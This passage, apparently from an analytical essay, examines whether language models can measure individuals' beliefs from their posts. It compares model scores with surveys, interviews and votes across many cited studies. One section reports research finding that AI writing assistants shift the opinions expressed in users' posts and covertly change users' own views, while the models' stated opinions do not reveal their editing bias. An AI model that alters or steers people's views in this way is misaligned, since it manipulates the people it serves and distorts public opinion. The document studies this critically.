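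The within-party results are probably a better guide to how well models would rate ordinary writers. Most people aren't split into two distant groups as members of Congress are, especially on a question like how worried they are about AI. Distinguishing a fairly worried person from a very worried one is more like ranking two Democrats. Among Democrats, GPT-4's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average of many readers' ratings. Two individual readers' ratings of Democratic tweets correlated at only about 0.2, so a single post may not contain enough information for even human readers to agree on a rating.

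Ordinary writers have no party whip or press office, so they may be more candid and their beliefs may be easier to measure. But their posts are full of irony and replies to conversations that the model can't see, and none of the four tests measures which effect is larger. Le Mens and Gallego advise against using their method in a new domain without validating it there first. For people who have no voting record and no experts studying them, the most direct way to validate it is to ask them what they think.

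## Evidence from what the authors say about themselves

Suppose the person whose ten posts scored 8 for worry about AI rates their own worry at 3 in a survey. Surveys are imperfect, but researchers have compared people's survey answers with scores based on their writing for concern about AI, views on vaccines, political party, personality and values. The correlations range from almost zero to about 0.7.

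### The European consultation on AI

Between February 2020 and April 2021, companies, public authorities, charities and citizens sent the European Commission 857 submissions on how to regulate AI. For 348 of these, the submitters also answered survey questions about how concerned they were about AI's safety and its effects on people's rights, and how important they considered explainability, which means that people can find out why an AI system made a decision. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina had the open-weight model Qwen3.5 score each text for the same three things from 0 to 5.

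They ran the model five times, and the runs agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.99. But the scores had little to do with the survey answers:

| Model's score for | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Convergent validity is poor, since the model's scores correlate only weakly with the survey answers on the same topic (0.03, 0.18 and 0.10). With 348 submissions, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.03 correlation runs from about −0.08 to 0.13, and even the upper end would be a weak correlation. Discriminant validity is poor too, since the model's score for concern about rights correlates almost as strongly with the survey answers on explainability (0.16) as with those on rights (0.18).

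Noise can't explain correlations this low. The model's scores contain almost none, with a reliability of 0.995. We don't know how reliable the survey answers are, but if half their variance were noise, the highest correlation we could observe would be √(0.995 × 0.5), or 0.71. Dividing by 0.71 to correct for noise raises the three correlations only to 0.04, 0.25 and 0.14. For a true correlation of 0.7 to appear as 0.18, the survey's reliability would have to be about 0.06.

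The survey answers don't look that random, since submitters who reported high concern about safety rated explainability 1.7 points higher than the others did. But many submitters may have chosen answers near the top of the scale, which would leave few real differences for the model to detect. Correcting for noise wouldn't fix this problem, which Batzdorfer and Santagiustina mention.

The main objection, which they also raise, is that the model and the submitters answered different questions. The model had to judge whether the text talked about safety risks, accidents or reliability, and give 0 if it didn't. The submitters said how concerned they were. A charity that worried about safety but used its submission to write about facial recognition would get a 0 for safety. The score therefore mixes how worried the submitters are with what they chose to write about, which is the problem of position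 and salience again.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then told the model to predict the submitters' survey answers and gave it some examples. The correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16, which they take as a sign that the problem isn't just the prompt. They may be right, but the new prompt wasn't a good test of this. The model was supposed to predict concern, but the scoring rules still measured prominence, with 0 for anything the text didn't mention, 1 or 2 for a passing mention and 5 for a central theme. Letting the model answer NA when a submission didn't mention a topic would be a fairer test.

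The mismatch also depended on who was writing. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put the text scores and survey answers on a common scale, averaged each across the three topics, and subtracted the survey average from the text average. The gap was +1.00 for business associations and +0.24 for companies, but −0.15 for NGOs, −0.20 for academics, −0.22 for citizens and −0.70 for public authorities. The figure for public authorities comes from only 15 submitters and has a confidence interval of −1.32 to −0.07.

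One explanation is that business associations emphasise the risks of AI more in public than in a survey, perhaps to appear responsible. Another is that they write thorough submissions that touch on every topic, which score higher under the prompt. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't claim to have measured anyone's strategy. Either way, comparing the groups by text scores alone would overestimate how concerned business associations say they are relative to everyone else.

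These results come from one consultation and one model, and most of the submitters were organisations. Only 26 of the 295 submitters in the comparison between groups were EU citizens. In an organisation, a committee might write the submission while one employee fills in the survey, so the submission and the survey answers could differ even if everyone wrote what they believed. The results are therefore only weak evidence about how well a model would measure one person's beliefs from their posts.

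### Human readers and survey answers

People have trouble with this task too. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,129 Americans who had given their Twitter handles in a survey. The researchers read these people's tweets about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns or COVID-19 vaccines and judged whether each person was for, against or neutral. They then compared their judgements with the person's survey answers, leaving out tweets on which either of the two readers had no confidence.

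Among people whose survey answers weren't neutral, the readers were right over 90% of the time when they judged someone to be against masks or vaccines. But about 30% of the people they judged to be in favour had said the opposite in the survey.

That 30% partly reflects how Joseph and colleagues chose the tweets. They aimed for equal numbers of people who were for masks, against them and neutral, whereas 66% of the respondents they could classify were pro-mask and 15% were anti-mask. If the readers misjudged anti-mask people just as often in a representative sample, only about 9% of their pro-mask judgements would be wrong. The error rate for a score therefore depends on how common each view is among the people being scored, even if the reader's skill stays the same.

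The readers did much worse with people whose survey answers were neutral. They almost never recognised them, and 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines. Joseph and colleagues think people mostly tweet once they have made up their minds, while surveys also reach them before that. Some people who were reluctant about the vaccine in the survey later got vaccinated and tweeted about it.

Changes of mind explain only part of the disagreement, because two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, however much time had passed between them. The definitions also differed. The survey counted people as pro-mask if they said they closely followed mask-wearing guidelines, which someone might do while complaining about it online. A language model that matched these readers perfectly would repeat all their errors.

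Two studies avoid the problem of timing because sports fans rated their experience at a game from 0 to 10 and explained the rating in the same survey. A GPT model then predicted each rating from the written comment alone. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes a fan who wrote "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2." The prediction reflected the fan's reaction to that day, but the fan's own rating reflected a broader view of going to games.

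*The signal is the ceiling* (2026) argues that such gaps aren't random. An open question brings specific incidents to mind, while a rating sums up the whole experience, including things few people write about, such as a comfortable seat and a cold beer. The model may also give too much weight to words like "awful", as *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* acknowledges. Something similar could happen with the ten posts, since a person might post only when an AI story alarms them and still be only moderately worried overall, without hiding anything.

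### Party, personality and values

Models do better with broad characteristics that affect much of what a person writes. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B can guess whether people are Republicans or Democrats. Its two datasets contain 22,265 arguments by 3,511 users of Debate.org, where people could state their party on their profiles, and Reddit comments by about 2,000 people.

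The model guessed from one text at a time and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. For Debate.org, a text was everything a user wrote in one debate, and for Reddit it was a user's comments in one forum. The best method for classifying a user was a majority vote among the guesses with the highest confidence. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-4o. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

| What the model classified | Debate.org | Reddit |
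|---|---|---|
| One text, any topic | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| One text, not about politics | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| A user, from texts not about politics | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A user, from texts about politics | 0.75 | 0.83 |

How well the model classified users depended heavily on the topic. On Debate.org, the F1 score was 0.74 from debates about religion, 0.70 from science and 0.69 from health, and lower for sport, music and fashion. F1 also differed with the model's confidence, from around 0.5 for the texts with the lowest confidence to above 0.8 for those with the highest.

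Only the Debate.org labels are self-reports. Lee and colleagues labelled Reddit users as Republicans if their comments in r/Conservative got more upvotes than downvotes on average, and as Democrats for the same pattern in r/democrats. They excluded both forums from the model's input. The labels are probably right for most people, but they are inferred from behaviour, and people whose comments are upvoted in a partisan forum may be easier to recognise than the average voter. The higher Reddit scores are therefore weaker evidence than the lower Debate.org ones. Both datasets also leave out independents, and knowing someone's party isn't enough to tell what they think about any particular question.

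Psychologists usually measure personality, another broad characteristic, with questionnaires about the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work by Peters and Matz in which models scored people on these traits from their Facebook posts, and the scores correlated with the people's own answers at 0.29 to 0.33. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.3 means that the model ranks two randomly chosen people in the same order as their own answers do about 60% of the time, compared with about 75% for a correlation of 0.7.

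Other texts seem to contain more information. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. Scores from seven commercial models agreed with people's self-reports about as well as ratings by others usually do, or better. Averaging the models' scores gave the closest agreement.

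In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues got weak results when they prompted GPT-5 mini, without fine-tuning it, to score 518 interviews. GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on 80% of the interviews, did much better on the rest, with correlations up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that prompting without training gave the worst results.

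The 0.72 correlation comes from only about 100 people and the better of two training runs. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the questions differed between groups. If the groups also differ in average conscientiousness, a fine-tuned model could achieve a fairly high correlation by identifying who is a firefighter, much as a method can do well on the US Senate by identifying who is a Republican.

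*AI and My Values* (2026) compared people's scores on a standard values questionnaire with scores that a model inferred from their casual conversations with a chatbot. The rank correlation across 19 values was about 0.58. When participants saw both profiles without knowing which was which, 75% said the questionnaire represented them better. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2, apparently because it hadn't come up in conversation. The consultation prompt required the same mistake of giving a low score to something a person hadn't mentioned.

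### Predicting survey answers from interviews

The most favourable results for specific opinions come from long interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for two-hour interviews with an AI interviewer about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and answered most of its questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a participant said and answers the survey as that person would. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview.

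| Basis for the answers | Share matching the participant's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics, including political views | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview closes half of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching participants as well as they matched themselves.

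Park and colleagues also used the retest to correct for noise. On questions with ordered answers, predictions based on interviews and other survey answers correlated with the participants' own answers at 0.64, which rose to 0.74 after correcting for noise in both the predictions and the answers. With enough material, a model can therefore predict a good part of what people will say about their attitudes. But the model did no better than demographics at predicting how participants would play economic games for real money.

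An interview is very different from ten posts. The participants cooperated for two hours, produced about 6,500 words each and answered questions on topics they might never have posted about. They also gave both their interview and survey answers to researchers in private. The amount of text may matter less than its coverage. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

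Some successors to this study replace the interview with other survey answers. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes a dataset called Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 people each answered 500 questions and the model has to predict the answers to 88 of them. This tests whether a model can predict some self-reports from others and involves no inference from ordinary writing.

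### Why prediction isn't measurement

Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For the other half, the model had to rely on what people like the participant usually think. It can often guess correctly that way, but those guesses don't measure the participant's own beliefs.

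*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests how well models guess a person's belief without being given anything the person wrote about it. Nine small open-weight models predicted whether Debate.org users agreed with statements like "Euthanasia should be legal". The models were given no information about the user, a demographic profile, the user's positions on other statements, or both the profile and the positions. Malone and colleagues excluded other statements that were too similar to the one being predicted.

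With no information about the person, the average F1 score was 50.5 out of 100. It rose to 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with the person's positions on other questions, and 57.8 with both. The best model, Phi-4, reached 63.5. Larger models would probably do better, but these scores already show that a model can beat chance without evidence of what the person thinks about the question being tested.

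Demographics helped the model most on politics and religion, while other positions helped more on sport and entertainment. Malone and colleagues suggest this is because political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity. That seems plausible, but their "demographics" include the user's political and religious ideology, so in those two areas the model was partly relying on beliefs the user had already declared.

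To see the difference between predicting and measuring, suppose there are two parties of equal size, and 80% of one party's members and 20% of the other's want stricter AI regulation. A model that uses only party membership will be right about 80% of people, and its answers will correlate with their beliefs at 0.6, far higher than any correlation in the consultation study. But it will be wrong about everyone who disagrees with most of their party. If one of them changes their mind and stays in the party, the model's score for them will stay the same.

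On the realist view, the party-based score therefore isn't a valid measure of the belief, no matter how strongly the two correlate. The consultation scores at least depend on something the submitters chose to write.

A useful test of whether a score measures a belief is whether it would change if the person's belief changed and everything else about them stayed the same. Even if all measurement works through correlates, some correlates pass this test better than others. A thermometer measures temperature by the length of a column of liquid, which works because heat makes the liquid expand. Someone's view on AI regulation usually doesn't determine their party, so a score based on party could stay the same when their view changed. An intermediate case is someone who writes that AI companies should have to pass safety tests. This is good evidence that they want stricter regulation, even if they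 never say so in those words, and a dispositionalist might say it is part of what wanting stricter regulation consists of.

One practical check is to compare the scores with predictions from demographics alone. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) did this for models that had extensive data about each person. Their accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models that had only demographics. The extra data did improve the correlation between predicted and actual differences between people, although the correlation remained modest. Accuracy alone would have missed this improvement, so it's worth reporting both accuracy and correlation.

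The second test is to look at people whose views are unusual for their group. A method that measures belief should still identify many of their views correctly, while one that relies on group membership will get nearly all of them wrong.

A simpler shortcut is to copy the person's answer to a similar question. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, had three language models predict missing answers in two surveys about vehicles, and compared them with a program that copied the person's answer to the most similarly worded question. The language models usually did better, but their advantage shrank when they were given fewer known answers, and in one survey it disappeared. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) raises the same concern about earlier work that used surveys with many similar questions.

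A company that wants to know how someone would probably answer a question may not care how the model worked it out. The method matters more in research, because guesses based on which traits and opinions usually go together make people look more consistent than they are. Among Park and colleagues' participants, the average correlation between an attitude and the person's political ideology was 0.26. In the answers Claude predicted from demographics, it was 0.57, and with interviews and other survey answers it was still 0.38. A researcher who used the predicted answers to study how far ideology shapes Americans' opinions would greatly overestimate its influence.

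### From groups to individuals

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Belief Inference*, Papakonstantinou, Zhiteneva and colleagues (2025) studied how beliefs relate to one another. They collected 3,082 posts by 346 users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Their method first extracts explicit statements of belief from a post. GPT-4o then scores from 1 to 7 how far those statements support a broader belief from a Pew survey, such as the belief that the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests.

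GPT-4o came within one point of the agreed human rating 53% of the time before fine-tuning and 82% after. Individual human coders did so 81% of the time. For users who weren't in the training data, the fine-tuned model's figure fell to 73%.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues then calculated how strongly each pair of beliefs correlated across the Reddit users and compared the results with a separate survey of Americans. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.56, so pairs of beliefs that went together in the survey tended to go together on Reddit too. This is encouraging, especially since most users had posted about only a few of the topics and Reddit users aren't typical Americans. However, the researchers plot only eight beliefs and describe the comparison as qualitative.

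But the Reddit users never took the survey, so no one checked whether any user's scores matched that user's own answers. The overall pattern can be right even when most individuals' scores are wrong. For example, if we had perfect scores for every user on every belief and randomly shuffled the complete sets of scores among users, every average and every correlation between beliefs would stay the same.

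Averages can also be accurate when individual scores aren't. If the errors in people's scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error is about ±3.9 for one person but only about ±0.12 for the average of 1,000 people. But if business associations consistently sound more concerned in public than in surveys, averaging more of them won't remove that difference.

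Even a high correlation with self-reports leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. Suppose people's own ratings of their worry about AI have a standard deviation of 2 points. If we know nothing about someone, our best guess is the average, with a 95% margin of about ±3.9. A score that correlates with self-reports at 0.7, near the top of the range in these studies, narrows that margin only to ±2.8.

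## Evidence on whether people write what they believe

A model that interpreted every post correctly would still get a person's belief wrong if the person wrote something they didn't believe. Such posts may explain part of the gap between texts and survey answers in the European consultation.

### Public and private opinion

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people weigh the discomfort of hiding a view against the social penalty for expressing it, which shrinks as more people express the same view. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of others who must express the view before they will.

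Kuran used an example like the following to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. Ten people all privately oppose their government. One will say so regardless of what the others do. The other nine will each speak only once a certain share of the group has spoken: 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. The first person speaks, which makes 10%, and nobody joins. If one of the 20% thresholds is lowered to 10%, that person joins too, which brings the total to 20% and triggers the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are speaking. Someone who interpreted every statement correctly would report 10% opposition in the first case and 90% in the second, although all ten people oppose the government in both.

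The model shows only how large the gap can get. Most people who post about AI face much milder pressure than East Germans did, and it can push in either direction. Someone at an AI company might play down their worry in front of colleagues, while someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe might exaggerate it. Scoring posts that the same person wrote for different audiences would reveal the inconsistency, but not which posts were sincere.

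Ironic writers also write things they don't believe, but they usually want readers to notice. A better model with more context can therefore fix many mistakes about irony. People who falsify their preferences, by contrast, try not to leave clues.

### Who stays silent

Many people avoid a subject instead of lying about it. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people are worried about AI, and 40% of the worried people post about it, compared with 10% of the others. That makes 200 worried posters and 50 unworried ones. A model that classified every poster correctly would label 80% of them as worried, although only 50% of the whole group is. Collecting more posts wouldn't correct this error. Correcting it would require knowing what share of each group posts, which probably means running a survey.

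It is also hard to infer what a person believes from their silence. In a survey that Benoit and colleagues use as an example, 58 experts rated the positions of British parties, but only 29 gave Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, a position on immigration. The others may have thought the party had no policy, or they may not have known what it was. Similarly, someone who never posts about AI might have no opinion, or might have a strong one that they keep to themselves.

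### Speeches and votes in the Swiss parliament

Comparing what the same people do in two settings can show how much the setting matters. Schwarz, Traber and Benoit (2015), in *Estimating intra-party preferences*, did this for 30 members of the Swiss parliament who took part in a debate on nuclear power in 2002–03. They estimated one set of ideal points from 66 votes and used Wordfish to estimate another from 275 speeches.

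The two sets correlated at 0.94. As in the US Senate, much of that correlation probably comes from the distance between two camps, here the supporters and opponents of nuclear power. Within the Social Democrats and within the Greens, members voted almost identically, but their speeches put them at noticeably different positions.

The usual explanation is that party leaders care more about how members vote than what they say, so members can be more honest when they speak. Swiss members are unusually free to do so, since any member can propose an amendment and get five minutes to defend it.

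But the speeches also followed local opinion. In a referendum in May 2003, support for phasing out nuclear power ranged from 23% in the canton of Aargau, which has three of the country's five reactors, to 52% in Basel-Stadt. Among members with the same party and voting record, each extra percentage point of support in a member's canton went with a shift of 0.016 towards the anti-nuclear end of the speech scale. Over the whole 29-point range, the shift is 0.46, or almost half a standard deviation, with a wide confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.90.

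Schwarz and colleagues conclude that members vote with their parties but speak to their constituents. If that is right, neither the votes nor the speeches show what members privately think. But members from Basel may really be more opposed to nuclear power, perhaps because they live near a French reactor or because voters chose them for that reason. In that case, their speeches reveal more about their beliefs than their votes do. Confidential survey answers from the same members could help separate these explanations, but the study didn't include any.

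Some of the differences may also come from Wordfish. Schwarz and colleagues point out that an anti-nuclear member who adopts the other side's technical and economic vocabulary may get a more pro-nuclear score, as happened to Max Baucus in the US Senate. A language model could probably avoid that mistake, but it would be no better at distinguishing conviction from an appeal to voters.

Members' roles also affect whether they speak and what they say. In Swiss debates, some speakers present their party's official position, and others present the view of a committee's majority. Sitting on the relevant committee multiplied a member's odds of speaking by about 150. Members on the left were also more likely to speak. Schwarz and colleagues found no sign that members who disagreed with their party spoke less often, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. They also cite work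 by Proksch and Slapin on Britain and Germany, where party leaders have more reason to protect the party's image and keep potential dissenters from speaking. A party can look united in a collection of speeches because its dissenting members did not get to speak.

### Decentralisation and what manifestos leave out

Parties can also leave unpopular positions out of their manifestos. This may be why language models in Benoit and colleagues' study agreed with experts much less on decentralisation than on the other five issues. Nearly every manifesto favours decentralisation, but the experts saw bigger differences between parties than the manifestos showed. The same was true to a lesser degree of environmental policy.

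On one reading, the models failed, because Benoit and colleagues want to estimate the positions that motivate party leaders' actions in government. By that standard, it is wrong to score a party as favoring decentralization if it would concentrate power in the capital.

The other reading is that the models correctly identified what the parties chose to say. The best evidence for this is that the Manifesto Project's human coders also found almost no opposition to decentralisation in the same manifestos. Benoit and colleagues take this view in a later summary of the study, attributing the gap to parties' strategy of not stating unpopular positions.

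The manifesto scores can accurately measure the stance a party expresses and still be wrong about the position it holds. The evidence that the scores capture the expressed stance is stronger than the evidence that parties write strategically, because the strategic explanation assumes that the experts were right, and two groups of experts agreed less with each other on decentralisation than on any other issue. Parties might also sincerely favour some decentralisation but disagree about how much, and a vague promise of more local control wouldn't reveal the difference. A useful test would be whether the manifesto scores or the expert scores better predict what parties do in government.

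The same problem could affect scores for individuals whenever one answer is socially expected. Almost everyone who posts about AI says it should be safe, so a score for "support for AI safety" might differ little between people who would make very different choices about safety.

### Whether there is a stable belief to find

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether survey answers reflect settled beliefs at all, so when people's posts and a survey disagree, the survey is not necessarily correct.

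The debate began with Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people answered the same policy question differently from one interview to the next. If they had gradually changed their minds, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1958 answers better than their 1960 ones. On some questions, the 1956 answers predicted both about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority had stable views on these questions and that many of the others answered more or less at random.

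In the simplest version of this account, a share p of people always give the same answer and everyone else picks at random from the same range of answers. The correlation between any two interviews is then p, so a correlation of 0.3 means that only 30% of people have a real view. The other 70% have no belief to measure, so any score a model gives them is made up. A good method would need to be able to report that someone has no view.

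Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that much of the instability was measurement error. Perhaps nearly everyone has a stable view but vague questions measure it badly. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on, and the questions are equally reliable each time, then

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If all three correlations are 0.3, the reliability is 0.3. Correcting for noise gives a correlation of 0.3 / 0.3, or 1, between people's true scores. So the data that suggested 70% of people had no view are also consistent with nobody changing their mind in four years.

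This calculation can't settle the dispute, because someone who answers at random also has a stable long-run average, somewhere near the middle of the scale. The correction would therefore give 1 even if Converse were right. Achen's more informative evidence is that the errors had little to do with people's education or interest in politics, which would be surprising if they came from people who had never thought about the issues.

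If Achen is right, each person has a true score that a single survey question measures poorly. If the question's reliability is 0.3, we would expect even a perfect model's scores to correlate with the answers at only √0.3, or about 0.55. Averaging the answers to five equally reliable questions would raise the reliability to 0.68 and that correlation to 0.83.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argue that most people have conflicting considerations about an issue and answer using whichever ones come to mind. Suppose 60% of someone's thoughts about AI are worrying and 40% are reassuring, and they answer according to the first one they think of. They will give the same answer in two surveys with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, even though nothing about them has changed. Zaller and Feldman also had survey interviewers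 ask people what was going through their minds, and people who mentioned conflicting considerations gave less stable answers.

On this account, a true score would be the overall balance of someone's considerations. A single number doesn't show how mixed they are. A 6 could describe someone who is always slightly worried or someone who alternates between dread and excitement. Posts, like survey answers, are samples of these considerations. Ten posts spread over several months might cover more of them than one survey answer does, although the news and the audience influence which ones come up. When the posts and the survey answer differ, both may be accurate samples of the same mixed opinion.

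These accounts probably describe different people and different questions. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan's estimates imply that about four sevenths of the variation in Americans' opinions on prominent issues is stable, which is too much for most people to be answering at random. Fewer people may have settled views on newer or more technical questions, such as how to regulate AI.

### Writing with AI help

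Even a sincere writer may publish words that a language model chose. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool that used a language model to improve people's posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, gets back a post urging everyone to embrace it, likes the new version and publishes it. A model that scores the published post will overestimate the writer's enthusiasm.

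Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether language models systematically change the opinions expressed in text they edit. They gave nine models human-written tweets and arguments on 13 contested topics and told them to keep the user's voice and meaning. They scored each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using classifiers that compare a text with labelled examples. When asked to improve tweets, Gemma 3 12B moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models mostly had similar biases. Models tended to push posts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against the death penalty, according to a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*).

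Two results suggest that Tsirtsis and colleagues were measuring opinion, not just clarity of wording. Their score is the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, so clearer wording could change it without changing the opinion. But clearer wording should raise the scores of supportive posts and lower those of opposing posts, and they still found a shift in one direction after averaging over both. When they instructed the models to take a more conservative viewpoint, the shift in favour of abortion shrank and sometimes reversed.

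Different models bias the posts they edit in similar directions, so averaging over many authors won't remove the error, even if the authors use different assistants. Asking an assistant for its opinion isn't a reliable way to correct the error either, because the models' stated opinions correlated with their editing biases at only 0.41. On atheism, the models stated favourable opinions but tended to make posts less favourable to it.

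AI help can also make writing more neutral. Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reports that extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when instructed to edit only the grammar. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that rewriting kept the core content but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. These results are compatible if models keep an author's main point but change how strongly the author puts it. That would be a serious problem for stance inference, because the strength of the wording may be the only difference between a text rated 6 and one rated 8.

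An AI writing assistant can change a writer's views as well as their text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

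*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people who wrote about standardised testing with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions, so checking how much of a text came from the AI wouldn't reveal everyone it had influenced. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, people who used the assistant moved away from opinions they had given weeks earlier, while the control group didn't. Warning people about the bias made no difference.

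This complicates the use of surveys to validate scores. If an assistant changes only the text, the text will tend to differ from the author's survey answers. If it changes both, they may match closely while both differ from what the author would have said the day before. Whether the score is then right depends on whether the author's belief has changed. Dolan reports several possible explanations for the shift, including that writing with the assistant makes one side's arguments easier to remember. If so, in Zaller and Feldman's terms, the assistant would have changed which considerations came to mind, and the effect could fade as others returned. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so surveying the same people again a month later would be a good next step.

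## Experiments that change the cue and keep the text

Social pressure, party discipline and AI assistants all distort a text before a model scores it. To find errors that the model adds, a researcher can have it score the same sentence under two different authors' names. If the scores differ by more than they do between identical runs, they must partly reflect the views the model associates with each author, since the words are the same.

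A correlation between party and score wouldn't show that the names affect the score, since conservatives may get conservative scores because they write conservative things. Assigning the names to texts at random removes the link between the name and what the text says, so an average difference in score between names is an effect of the names.

### Party labels on identical sentences

Party labels affect human coders too. For *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed everything that identified the party. They then added one of four party labels at random, or none, so a statement might begin "We Greens stand for" or "We Social Democrats stand for". Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive about immigration, negative, or neutral. The coders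 gave more positive ratings under the Green label, especially when the statement was ambiguous. The labels of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models don't remember earlier prompts, so each could rate all five versions of every statement. The table shows how much each label multiplied the odds of a more positive rating, converted from their regression coefficients. A value of 1 means the label had no effect.

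| Party label | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| SPÖ (centre-left) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| ÖVP (centre-right) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| FPÖ (radical right) | 0.45 | 0.06 |

(Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's abstract words the FPÖ result the other way round, but in their data, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers re-analysed it, the label made ratings more negative.)

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that models, unlike people, respond to the labels of centrist parties. The evidence is good for the SPÖ but weak for the ÖVP. The human estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten coders. Their 95% confidence interval for the ÖVP runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, which includes the models' estimate of 0.7. The interval for the SPÖ runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, well below the models' 2.8.

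Odds also exaggerate the gap somewhat, because models answer more consistently than people, and the same nudge changes a consistent rater's odds more. Percentage points are easier to interpret. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), Vallejo Vera and Driggers applied the same statistical model to language models and people. The Green label raised the probability of a positive rating by 46 points for language models and 22 points for people. Without adjustment for differences between statements, the effect on language models was only 14 points, probably because a label has little effect on the rating of a statement that is already clear.

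GPT-4o's changes also went in one direction. Of the statements it rated neutral without a label, it rated 18% positive and none negative when the SPÖ label was added. Human coders changed similar shares of their ratings in each direction, which looks more like noise.

Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect. If anything, that instruction slightly strengthened the positive effect of the two left-wing labels.

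The effect disappeared on less divisive subjects. Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same labels to 200 statements from Austrian debates and press releases on a range of other issues, and the party named in the label made no systematic difference. So a label seems to matter when the model clearly associates the party with a view on the subject. Adding the label "AI safety researcher" to the ten posts about AI would probably raise the worry score, while adding "dentist" would probably change it little.

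Benoit and colleagues, by contrast, got almost identical scores after removing party names from their manifesto summaries. The results probably differ because these summaries used hundreds of words to describe a party's position on one issue, so the party's name added little information. A single post is closer in length to one of the Austrian statements.

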